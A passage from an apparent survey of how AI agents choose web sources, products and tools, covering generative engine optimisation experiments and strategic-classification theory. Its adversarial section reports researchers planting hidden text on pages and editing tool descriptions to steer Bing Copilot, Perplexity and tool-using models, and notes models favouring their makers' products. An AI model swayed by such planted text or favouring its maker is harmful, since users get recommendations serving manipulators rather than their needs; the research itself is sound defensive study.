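Chen and colleagues also sorted the sources for 300 consumer-electronics questions into companies' own sites, social sites, and independent media and reviewers, which marketers call *earned media*. Google's results were 41% earned media, 34% social sites and 26% companies' own sites. Earned media made up 65% of Claude's citations, 57% of GPT-4o's, 50% of Perplexity's and 46% of Gemini's. Social sites made up only 1% of Claude's citations and 8% of GPT-4o's.

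The preference for independent coverage depends on the question. Earned media supplied 59–86% of the AI systems' citations when the user was comparing products, but brands' own sites supplied 52–68% when the user was ready to buy. This is reasonable, since a reviewer is a better judge of headphones than their maker, and the maker's site is a good place to buy them. However, independent media are not always careful. Google's results included weak review sections from well-known magazines.

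The AI systems also cited newer pages than Google returned. For consumer electronics, the median cited page was 62 days old for Claude, 80 for GPT-4o and 90 for Perplexity, compared with 130 for Google. For cars, the AI systems' medians ranged from 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 for Google, but the researchers could find dates for only 44% of Google's car pages, so the gap for cars is uncertain. Recency is a useful sign of quality for a page about a phone but a poor one for a page about the history of the car, and a site can change a page's date without changing its content.

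None of these comparisons changed pages at random, so they can't separate a model's preferences from the effect of what its search engine returned. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues came closer to doing so by giving GPT-4o a fixed set of excerpts and asking it to rank the brands or firms in them. Shuffling the excerpts moved well-known names by 2.3 places on average and obscure ones by 4.15. When the researchers told the model to rely only on the excerpts, the figure for obscure names fell to 0.46. Unlike the shopping agents' position bias, this sensitivity to order could be mostly removed with an instruction, at least for obscure names.

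The model also relied on its memory. On average, 16% of the names in its rankings for well-known products did not appear in any of the excerpts. A famous brand can therefore appear in an answer without a supporting page. An obscure brand depends on which pages the agent finds, and even on the order in which the agent reads them.

How a page is written matters too, but the evidence is older. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. That fits the coffee machine result, where an expert's endorsement worked without any proof that the expert existed, but only if the expertise was relevant.

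Models also seem to favour text written by other models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, with one option described by a person and the other by an LLM. The models tended to choose the option the LLM had described. MediaCat quotes the researchers' warning about "future AI systems implicitly discriminating against humans as a class". The cause of the preference is unclear, because the LLM's descriptions may have been more complete or easier to compare with the request. AI-written text also varies in how persuasive it is. Buecheler and colleagues tested twelve truthful LLM rewrites of one product description and found effects equivalent to price changes of 2.3% to 8.0%. Laurito and colleagues tested models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is unclear how strong the preference is in today's agents.

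### Software tools

The best evidence on recent models is about how they select tools. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. An agent can't see a tool's code, only the name of the server that offers it and the tool's name, description and *parameter schema*, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. An email tool's schema might contain the fields "to", "subject" and "body".

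In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested which of these four decides the choice. They ran GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026 on five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order. In each main comparison, the tools did the same job and differed in only one part, and the researchers rotated the tools' order.

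The schema mattered most, although its main purpose is to tell the agent how to call a tool it has already chosen. In a conditional logit model like the one used for the mock shop, the typical weight among the clear effects was 3.82 for the schema and 1.48 for the server name. At those weights, a tool competing with two otherwise identical rivals would have a 96% chance of being chosen if it alone had the better schema, and a 69% chance if it alone had the better server name. Tool names rarely mattered. Descriptions that explained the inputs helped in 21 of 30 tests and clearly hurt in none.

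Small changes to a tool's input fields had large effects on how often models chose it. In a choice between two tools, renaming an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut its share of selections to 1–10%, while renaming it to "receiver" left its share at 35–51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" implies an account number, which the user hasn't supplied. That would be a sensible reason to avoid the tool, and the penalty disappeared when both tools carried the same explanation of the field. Models also preferred separate fields to a single field that combined several inputs. When filing a software issue, they chose the tools with separate fields at least 93% of the time.

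When tools differed only in name, their position usually determined which one the models picked. In two-way choices between order-placing tools, all five models picked the first tool in at least 92% of trials. The researchers switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so given Wadi and Ma's results, these figures may overstate the bias of an agent that reasons before choosing. A difference in function could also outweigh position. When the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for that, every model chose it every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also used the field name "recipient_id", three of the models chose it only 53–67% of the time. A badly named field could make an agent pick a tool that couldn't do what the user asked.

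Good descriptions give a tool a large advantage. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool server whose description met the researchers' standards for accuracy, completeness and concision won 72% of selections against functionally equivalent rivals, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Many developers could improve their descriptions honestly, because 3,449 of the 10,831 servers in the study gave a wrong meaning for some input. But an agent that can't see the code can't tell an accurate description from a plausible false one, so a dishonest developer could presumably gain the same advantage.

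### Quality and agreement between models

A preference that tracks quality should change when the signal stops being relevant. Several preferences do. Baig and colleagues found that the environmental certificate counted most when the traveller cared about the environment, and price counted most when the traveller was a family on a budget. The five tool-using models favoured the cc field only when the user needed it. The preferences for position and for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" fail this test, since neither signal gives the agent any information about the product.

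The agents in these experiments had no way to check ratings, reviews or endorsements, so a signal that passes the test could still be gamed.

Models largely share the sensible preferences. All three main models in the mock shop rewarded low prices, high ratings and the shop's endorsement, and most of the tool-using models preferred separate fields. Their responses to sales techniques vary more. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with few left in stock 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet chose them 19% of the time. The "9 out of 10" wording influenced GPT-4o's choices but not Llama-3.3-70B's.

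Comparing price-equivalents between models can be misleading because they depend on both a model's sensitivity to price and the sentence's effect on its choices. The price-equivalent of an expert endorsement was 19.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, yet all six models in the comparison chose the endorsed product at least 75% of the time when prices were equal. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with the strongest customer claims even at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%.

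Some models seem to favour their maker's products. In 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked frontier models to recommend products in 161 categories. Anthropic's models tended to recommend its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's tended to recommend Codex, although some GPT models recommended Claude. In 28 categories, all the models had the same top recommendation, so a newcomer there can't get around that preference by courting users of a different agent.

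Producers take a risk when they rely on a preference peculiar to one model, because a model update can act as a *demand shock*, a sudden change in what buyers want. A seller that had paid for a place in the mock shop's bottom row would have lost its advantage with the Gemini 2.5 Flash update. The differences between models suggest how large such shocks could be. If Gemini and GPT-4.1 bought a product equally often without the "overall pick" tag, the mock-shop estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would buy the tagged product 20% of the time when Gemini bought it 43% of the time. Preferences that models share are a better investment for producers, and the cheapest to exploit are those that an unverified sentence can trigger.

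## How much does a producer gain by adapting?

How much a producer gains by adapting depends heavily on what else can change. Most experiments rewrite one page and keep everything else fixed, including the user's question, the rival pages and the list of pages the agent reads. A producer can gain a great deal under those conditions.

### One page changes

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named GEO and first measured its effects in *GEO*. They took the top five Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had GPT-3.5 write an answer citing them. An LLM then rewrote one of the five pages, picked at random, and GPT-3.5 answered again. The nine rewriting methods included adding quotations, adding statistics and repeating the words of the question.

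An answer in prose has no first or tenth place, so the researchers needed a new measure of visibility. Their main one is the *position-adjusted word count*:

Imp(c) = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

The upper sum runs over the sentences that cite page c, and the lower sum over all sentences in the answer. Here |s| is the number of words in sentence s, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. If an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, the weights run from 0.78 for the first sentence to 0.37 for the last. The researchers then scale the scores to add up to 100%, which gives the first page 35% and the last page 17%.

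Before any rewriting, the average page scored 19.3%, close to the 20% that five equal pages would each get. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. This is the basis of the headline claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised the score to 25.2%, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a live service, quotations raised the score from 24.1% to 29.1%.

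Some of these gains came from gaming. In one example, the rewrite added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots at work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

Later tests on the same set of questions found smaller gains. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that adding quotations raised visibility by 19% and adding statistics raised it by 2% when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the answers. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found gains of 10% from quotations and 15% from statistics with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Newer models may not explain the whole drop, since the rewriting instructions differed too. Sourirajan and colleagues told their rewriting model not to invent quotations or figures.

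### Sales and tool calls

In a shop, a seller's gain can be measured directly in sales. Allouah and colleagues ran 200 trials in each of eight product categories to see how often a shopping agent bought each product. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave a second model, acting as the seller, the page, the product's features and every rival's market share, and told it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They ran the 200 trials again with the same page layouts, so that only the description had changed.

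Rewriting the product's description once significantly raised its market share in 6 of the 24 combinations of category and shopping agent, by 9.0 to 23.6 percentage points. The other 18 showed no significant change. Averaged over all categories, the product gained 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A real seller could gain less than these averages, because it may not know its rivals' market shares, or more, because it can try many descriptions and keep the best.

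Developers of software tools may gain more, because an agent has little besides the description to help it choose a tool. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions over ten times more than tools with the original ones. The developer's own gain would be smaller than that ratio suggests. If two tools start with equal use and one ends up with ten times as many calls as the other, its share rises from 50% to 91%. Its use less than doubles, while its rival loses more than four fifths of its calls.

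### Optimisers that learn what an agent prefers

Wu and colleagues' system, AutoGEO, learns a model's preferences from data, whereas adding quotations was a guess at them. For each of thousands of questions, it has an engine write an answer from five pages and finds the two pages whose visibility differs most. An LLM explains the difference and condenses the explanation into a short insight. There are tens of thousands of insights, so AutoGEO merges them into general rules in batches, then removes vague or spurious rules. One surviving rule is to cover a topic comprehensively. Another, specific to shopping questions, is to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

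AutoGEO then either puts the rules into the instructions of a powerful LLM, which rewrites the page, or uses them to train a small model to do so by *reinforcement learning*. In training, the small model tries several rewrites and learns to favour those with the highest reward, which combines the page's visibility, the share of rules the rewrite follows, and how well it keeps the original meaning. The small model costs about 0.7% as much to run as the LLM, but the gain is smaller.

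On research questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the version of AutoGEO with the powerful LLM raised a page's visibility from 20.2% to 43.8%. The best hand-written method, which polished the page's grammar and flow, reached 27.8%. AutoGEO's pages reached 35.5% when GPT-4o mini answered the questions and 30.5% when Claude 3 Haiku did. On shopping questions answered by Claude, visibility rose only from 20.7% to 23.5%. Two adversarial methods that Wu and colleagues tested on Gemini reached about 31%, so in that test, at least, a producer would have done better by following the engine's preferences than by attacking it.

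The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79–84% on the same questions, so a publisher could often write one page for all three. Rules for shopping questions overlapped with those for general questions by only 35–40%.

*AgenticGEO* chooses rewriting instructions for each page instead of applying fixed rules, because no single method suits every page. In its test, the nine standard methods failed to improve nearly half of the pages. AgenticGEO keeps an archive of instructions that differ in tone, format and reasoning, and an LLM repeatedly alters them to create new ones. A small model called the critic predicts how much each instruction would raise a page's visibility, so only a few need testing on the real engine. For a new page, the critic picks the most promising instruction, an LLM applies it, and the process repeats up to three times. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the answers, this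 raised visibility from 20.2% to 25.5%, compared with 23.7% for AutoGEO.

With 700 pieces of feedback from the engine, the system reached 98% of its best score, so a producer that can't see a selection policy may still learn to exploit it from fairly little feedback. *AgenticGEO* also proves that the system's average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero over time. But the proof assumes each strategy has a fixed value, so it doesn't cover an engine whose builder changes the policy in response.

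### Retesting the gains

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) gives the most reason to doubt that adapting helps. It tested nine rewriting methods in six domains (retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates) and measured whether a rewrite made the model cite a page earlier in its answer. With GPT-4o mini, only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain showed a significant improvement, all in retail or video games. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and every method made the model cite retail products later on average.

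The best method placed a short LLM-written summary at the top of the page. It moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average with GPT-4o mini. But 13% of the products fell, while 26% rose and 61% kept their place.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Aggarwal's to the choice of measure. A page can fill more of an answer without being cited any earlier in it. Which measure matters more depends on the producer. A seller wants to come first in a list of recommendations, while a propagandist may care more about how much of the answer repeats their claims.

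They also moved pages to first place in the text that the model read, without rewriting them. This improved a retail product's citation rank by 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as the best rewrite. They conclude that traditional SEO is still far more effective. That comparison favors SEO, because the researchers put the page first themselves, while a real site would have to earn or pay for that place and might fail.

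All these tests have the flaw Martinez criticizes, since they give the rewritten page directly to the model even if a search engine would no longer have found it. Kim and colleagues included the search stage. They rewrote pages that had reached the top ten after reranking, put them back into the collection and reran the whole search.

The methods tested lowered the chance of a citation on average, and AutoGEO did worst. The last column below is the citation rate divided by the share of pages that still reached the model.

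| Rewrite of the page's main text | Still in the top ten | Cited in the answer | Cited, if in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of ten methods | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| AutoGEO | 58% | 39% | 67% |

In the full search, AutoGEO lowers the citation rate by about a fifth, because 42% of the rewritten pages never reached the model. A test with fixed candidates would produce only the figures in the last column, where AutoGEO appears to raise the rate by a third. Those figures may slightly overstate AutoGEO's benefit, since the pages that stayed in the top ten were probably stronger to begin with.

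But Kim and colleagues' test is harsh in other ways. Every page started in the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but not bring one in. Their main retriever also matches words, so it ranks AutoGEO's long rewrites lower because users' search terms make up a smaller share of the text. AutoGEO's pages fell by 22 places in that retriever's ranking, but by only 1.5 places with a *dense retriever*, which compares meanings instead of exact words. The drop on a commercial engine could be anywhere between the two.

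Rewriting the fields that describe a page, such as its title, headings and summary, worked better than rewriting the main text. It increased the share of pages among the first 20 retrieved from 58% to 71%, and the citation rate from 50% to 52%. Kim and colleagues then designed a method that adapts the page to each stage of the search, partly by putting key names and numbers into these fields. This method raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, a relative gain of 16%. That gain is probably a better guide to what a publisher acting alone can expect than AutoGEO's doubling of visibility, although a page that starts outside the top ten might gain more.

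Kim and colleagues' optimisers also had to work without knowing the user's question, whereas *AgenticGEO* and the system from Sourirajan and colleagues both use it when they rewrite a page. A real page has to serve many questions its owner has never seen, so a rewrite that helps with one could easily hurt with another.

### When rivals adapt too

When pages' visibility scores add up to 100%, they can't all gain. When Aggarwal and colleagues had all five pages add citations to sources, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30%. This could help small sites compete with large companies, as they suggest, if Google had ranked the small sites too low because few others linked to them. But it could equally help a weak page overtake a good one, since every page had made the same kind of edit.

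Puerto and colleagues varied how many of ten competing products used the same method. The average gain fell steadily as more products adopted it, approaching zero when all ten had. The near-zero gain at full adoption is largely arithmetic, because ten products can't all move up the same list. Puerto and colleagues measured gains against each product's rank before any had adapted, but a seller deciding whether to adapt now has to compare adapting with not adapting while rivals do. A seller could therefore still lose by stopping, even when the average gain is near zero.

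In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) built web pages for invented cameras and added text, sometimes invisible to human readers, to steer the model towards one of them. The added text raised the rate at which Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended that camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the rate for real cameras from established brands (57.9%). The researchers had to name their own site in each request because their pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so the figures describe an older system.

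Nestaas and colleagues then let up to four competing products attack at once, on Bing and on Perplexity. However many were already attacking, another product did better by joining in. Yet when all four attacked, they all did worse than when none did. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party's best response leaves everyone worse off. With two camera makers it might look like this, where the percentages are invented to illustrate the pattern and show how often the agent recommends each camera:

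| | Maker B doesn't attack | Maker B attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Maker A doesn't attack** | A 60%, B 60% | A 20%, B 90% |
| **Maker A attacks** | A 90%, B 20% | A 40%, B 40% |

Like the two earbud makers who polished their pages, each camera maker does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking raises its result from 60% to 90% if the other maker doesn't attack, and from 20% to 40% if it does. Both therefore attack and end up at 40%, when each would have had 60% if neither had. The earbud makers lost only what they spent on polishing, but here the agent also makes fewer recommendations in total. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

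Ordinary rewriting creates a milder version of the same trap. Sourirajan and colleagues at the bank Capital One took sets of five pages and rewrote from zero to all four of one page's rivals, using a mix of methods that included AutoGEO. They then measured how that page performed with and without being rewritten itself.

They also trained a small model to take the rivals into account. It reads the question and all five pages, then chooses which of 15 rewriting methods to combine. The methods allow 32,768 combinations, so a search algorithm tried up to 50 for each training example. The model then learned from pairs of similar combinations in which one had clearly done better.

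The table shows how many points of visibility each method added, compared with leaving the page alone, when gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers:

| Method | No rival rewritten | Average over zero to four rewritten rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding quotations | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Adding statistics | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| AutoGEO | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| AgenticGEO | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Competitor-aware model | 12.6 | 11.9 |

The gain from rewriting a page hardly shrank when rivals rewrote theirs, but the score of an untouched page fell from 20.0% with no rewritten rivals to an average of 18.0%. When all four rivals had rewritten their pages, every rewrite that used a single method scored below the 20.0% that an untouched page had started with. A publisher in that position would have lost visibility despite rewriting its page, but on these averages it would have lost more by doing nothing. The competitor-aware model declined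 least, by 11.4% between no rewritten rivals and four.

The experiment gave only one of the five pages this competitor-aware help. If all five publishers used it, their average share would still be 20%, and each would have to pay for the service. These figures also come from fixed sets of candidate pages, so publishers may gain less from rewriting when a search engine first has to select the candidates.

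### What is left for users

A contest that leaves producers no better off on average could still improve the answers, if the rewritten pages are clearer or more complete. Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this. With Gemini, answers that drew on an AutoGEO page covered 42.4% of the key points in a reference answer, up from 40.3%, and scored slightly higher for clarity and insight. The two adversarial methods lowered all three scores slightly.

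Wu and colleagues conclude that AutoGEO achieves its gains without reducing accuracy, but their results for Claude 3 Haiku are mixed. Its precision score, one of two measures of how faithful an answer is to its sources, fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on research questions but rose from 53.5 to 75.9 on shopping questions. AutoGEO could also have only a limited effect on the whole answer, because just one of the five pages had changed.

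The most effective rewrites may also be the least faithful. Sourirajan and colleagues had an LLM grade the answers, and their competitor-aware model lowered the faithfulness score from 8.3 to 4.9 while raising the score for covering key points from 6.6 to 7.5. They point out that the faithfulness score penalises any departure from the original page, even a true and useful addition. But their grading didn't separate true additions from false ones, so users of these answers could be getting either.

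In Allouah and colleagues' shop, the rewrite changed only the description, so the extra sales were for the same product. A buyer gains if the old description left out something useful, but otherwise may end up with a product that suits them less well. The researchers measured which product the agent bought, but not how well it suited the buyer.

Users don't always lose when producers attack one another. Nestaas and colleagues also tested news plugins, which fetch headlines. Claude 3 Opus normally preferred a neutral plugin that drew on several news organisations, but a single-source plugin that attacked alone could override that preference. When several plugins attacked at once, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin throughout.

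## What does the theory of strategic classification predict?

The experiments so far have mostly measured what producers gain when the selection policy stays the same. *Strategic classification* is the theory of decision rules applied to people who know the rule and can spend money or effort to change the information it uses. The theory also covers which rule a builder should choose if it knows how producers will react. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the theory its standard form. Its opening example is a school that learns from its data that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

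Their model is a leader-follower game. The decision-maker first publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects. A subject with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

A rejected subject therefore makes the lowest-cost change that gets it accepted, if that cost is less than the value of acceptance. Otherwise it changes nothing. The decision-maker's payoff is the share of subjects it classifies correctly. The correct classification depends on a subject's original features, so the model treats every change as gaming.

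### A bar for quality

Suppose that producers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an agent sees a score that equals quality unless the producer games it. Being chosen is worth 1 to a producer, and raising the score costs 4 per unit, so a producer will add at most 0.25, which costs 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the agent wants only quality above 0.6, it should therefore require a score of 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. A producer of quality 0.7 will raise its score to 0.85, at a cost of 4 × 0.15 = 0.60, while one of quality 0.5 leaves its score alone because reaching 0.85 would cost 1.40, more than being chosen is worth.

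This rule sorts producers perfectly, but the only producers who game the score are good ones, with a quality between 0.6 and 0.85. They spend resources to get what they would have had anyway if nobody gamed.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the *social burden*, the average amount that a qualified subject would have to spend to be accepted. They prove that if a rule is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming, it also imposes a higher burden. Their proof assumes that looking better always costs more and looking worse is free, as in this example:

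| Bar | Unqualified producers admitted (share of all producers) | Average cost to a qualified producer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 (ignores gaming) | 25% | 0 |
| 0.725 | 12.5% | 0.08 |
| 0.85 (most accurate) | 0% | 0.31 |

Raising the bar halfway removes half of the mistakes and imposes a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues argue that most decision-makers should choose a point between the extremes, and the numbers here support this. But an agent's builder has little reason to do so, because the builder answers to users and the burden falls on producers.

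The perfect bar also works only if the cost of gaming is high enough. If scores can't exceed 1, the agent can set the bar at most 0.4 above the quality it wants, so the cost must be at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 per unit of score. At a cost of 2, producers can add 0.5 to their scores, so the bar would have to be 1.1, which no score can reach. If the agent sets the bar at 1 instead, every producer with quality above 0.5 gets in. At a cost of 1.25, the same bar admits everyone above 0.2, and the agent makes as many mistakes as if it had rejected every producer. An LLM that rewrites a page in seconds lowers the cost of gaming.

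### When some producers game better than others

A single bar also fails when costs differ. Suppose some producers hire a GEO firm, which halves their cost to 2 per unit. A bar of 0.85 admits these clients down to a quality of 0.35. Raising the bar to 1 admits clients with quality above 0.5 but shuts out everyone else below 0.75. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) found that when subjects have unequal abilities to manipulate, subsidising those who find it harder can leave that group worse off.

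Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight a decision-maker should give to such a signal. Search optimisation and fake reviews are two of their examples. With the letters changed to suit this example, a producer's visible score is

x = q + m · w · g

where q is its true quality, g its skill at gaming, m how easily anyone can manipulate the score, and w the weight the agent puts on the score. Producers game more when the weight is higher, because a higher score then earns them more. A high x could mean a good product or a skilled optimiser, and the agent can't tell which.

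The agent estimates quality as w · x plus a constant, and its loss is the average squared error. If m is 1, quality and gaming skill each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, and the agent picks the best constant, the loss comes to

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in quality. The second is the error from gaming, which grows quickly as the weight rises because producers game more and the agent relies more on the gamed result.

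| Rule | Weight w | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the weight that was right before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose the best weight, allowing for the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An agent that ignores gaming does no better here than one that ignores the score. Using new data to re-estimate the score's weight brings most of the improvement, and the best rule adds only a little more. However, Frankel and Kartik show that the gap between re-estimating and the best rule can be very large when the worst producers are also the best at gaming.

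The best weight is hard to keep, however. Once the agent uses 0.59, producers game the score less and it becomes more informative, so an analyst looking at the new data would recommend a weight of 0.74. If the builder follows that advice, gaming increases again. The builder has to commit to giving the score less weight than the new data seem to justify.

### Gaming versus improvement

Frankel and Kartik, like Hardt and colleagues, assume that producers can change their scores but not the quality of their products. If producers can also improve their products, putting less weight on ratings gives them less reason to make better earbuds. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can make people put their effort into improvement.

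One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples is a restaurant on a review site that ranks by ratings and number of visitors. Suppose an hour spent arranging fake reviews raises the restaurant's rating score by 3, an hour spent paying people to check in raises its visitor score by 3, and an hour spent on better cooking raises both by 2. (These numbers come from their example of a student who can study or cheat.) If the site ranks only by ratings, the restaurant does best by faking reviews, which adds 3 points an hour, while cooking adds 2. If the site averages the two scores, an hour of either kind of faking adds 1.5 points and an hour of cooking still adds 2. The restaurant then does best by improving its cooking, even though faking is still the quickest way to raise either score alone.

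The general test is how long it would take to fake the results of an hour's honest work. Here faking takes 2/3 of an hour for each score, or 4/3 hours in all, so honest work is more efficient. If the restaurant could fake 5 points an hour, faking would take only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 hours, and the restaurant could always replace cooking with faking and have time left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher scores can then get the restaurant to cook. They also prove that if any such rule can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the scores can too.

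This result supports the lesson from search spam that a signal works better as one of many, but adds the condition that each signal has to be faked in a different way. An LLM can add statistics, quotations and clear headings to a page in one pass, so an agent gains little by combining those three signals. Reviews on unrelated sites, return rates and repeat purchases would make a better combination, because a good product improves them all, while a cheat has to fake each one separately. Rewarding claims that the agent can verify would similarly make faking slower.

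To apply the test, a builder has to know which changes improve quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) treats this as a question of cause and effect. A better battery makes earbuds better, whereas a longer description only tends to accompany better earbuds. Data on past products may show that battery quality and description length both predict quality without showing which one causes it.

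### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

Builders often don't try to predict how producers will respond. They wait for the data to change and retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed when this works. A prediction is *performative* if it changes what it predicts, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. They write retraining as

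θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_t)

Here θ_t is the settings of the current rule, D(θ_t) is the data people produce in response to it, and ℓ is the loss. A rule is *stable* if retraining on the resulting data leaves it unchanged. The rule with a weight of 0.68 in Frankel and Kartik's example is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

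ε < γ/β

The three terms mean the following:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. It limits how far the data can shift when the rule's settings move by one unit. The distance between the old and new data is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if both were heaps of earth.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones. When γ is large, the data point clearly to one best rule, and a small shift in the data doesn't move it far.
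- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change. When β is large, a small shift in the data can change the best rule a lot.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size or less. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, it alternates between two rules forever. Something similar could happen with reviews. If an agent relies on them, producers fake them. The agent then learns to ignore reviews, so producers stop paying for fakes. The remaining reviews become reliable, and the agent learns to rely on them again.

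Convergence is harder when content is easy to rewrite. When Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring, ε was inversely proportional to the effort of changing one's features, so halving the effort doubled ε. But much of the web changes for reasons unrelated to agents, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can converge at a larger ε when the rule causes only part of the shift. If outside causes always account for at least half of the shift, the limit on ε doubles. Those outside changes also move the stable rule, so the builder may be retraining toward a rule that keeps changing.

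A stable rule may still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable rules lie close to the best rule when ε is small compared with γ. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε is between half the limit and the limit itself, so retraining converges, but to the worst possible rule.

A milder version of the problem occurs with the bar for quality. Suppose the agent measures scores in hundredths, starts with a bar of 0.60 and later learns the true quality of every producer. It finds that most producers at exactly 0.60 are bad ones that gamed their scores, so it moves the bar to 0.61. The gamers raise their scores to match, and the cycle repeats until the bar reaches about 0.73. At that point, half of the producers that raised their scores to reach the bar are good, and the agent has no reason to raise it again. It still admits about 12% of all producers by mistake,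 whereas a builder who had anticipated the gaming would have set the bar at 0.85 and made no mistakes. However, good producers spend far less effort meeting a bar of 0.73 than one of 0.85.

### Who leads and who follows

All of this assumes that the builder moves first. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order depends on how fast each side adapts. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers study it and write whatever gets through, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, a trick aimed at the current filter will fail within hours. The spammers do better to choose emails that will still earn clicks after the filter has reacted, so the spammers, now the slower side, lead.

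Zrnic and colleagues proved that when one side is much faster than the other, natural ways of learning lead to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. For logistic regression, a common kind of classifier, they also proved that both the decision-maker and the subjects prefer the subjects to lead, provided that the subjects can change only their features and not their true quality. A builder might therefore gain by updating more often, even though this lets the subjects lead.

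Leaders can also exploit a predictable follower. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the app to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

Parts of an AI agent's selection policy change at different speeds. Companies release new models every few months, and a producer can rewrite a page in minutes, so the model's learned habits probably lead and producers respond to them. A spam filter or search index that updates daily could follow, responding to what producers do. This suggests that producers can benefit from exploiting a preference built into the model until the next release, but a trick that the filter can learn to catch may not be worth the effort.

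### Secrecy

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" for a builder who wants to stop producers from gaming a rule, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, found a less obvious problem. They define the *price of opacity* as

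err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the true rule and f̂ is what subjects believe it to be. The first term is the error rate when subjects respond to their guess, and the second is the error rate when they know the rule. If the price is positive, the decision-maker would do better to publish.

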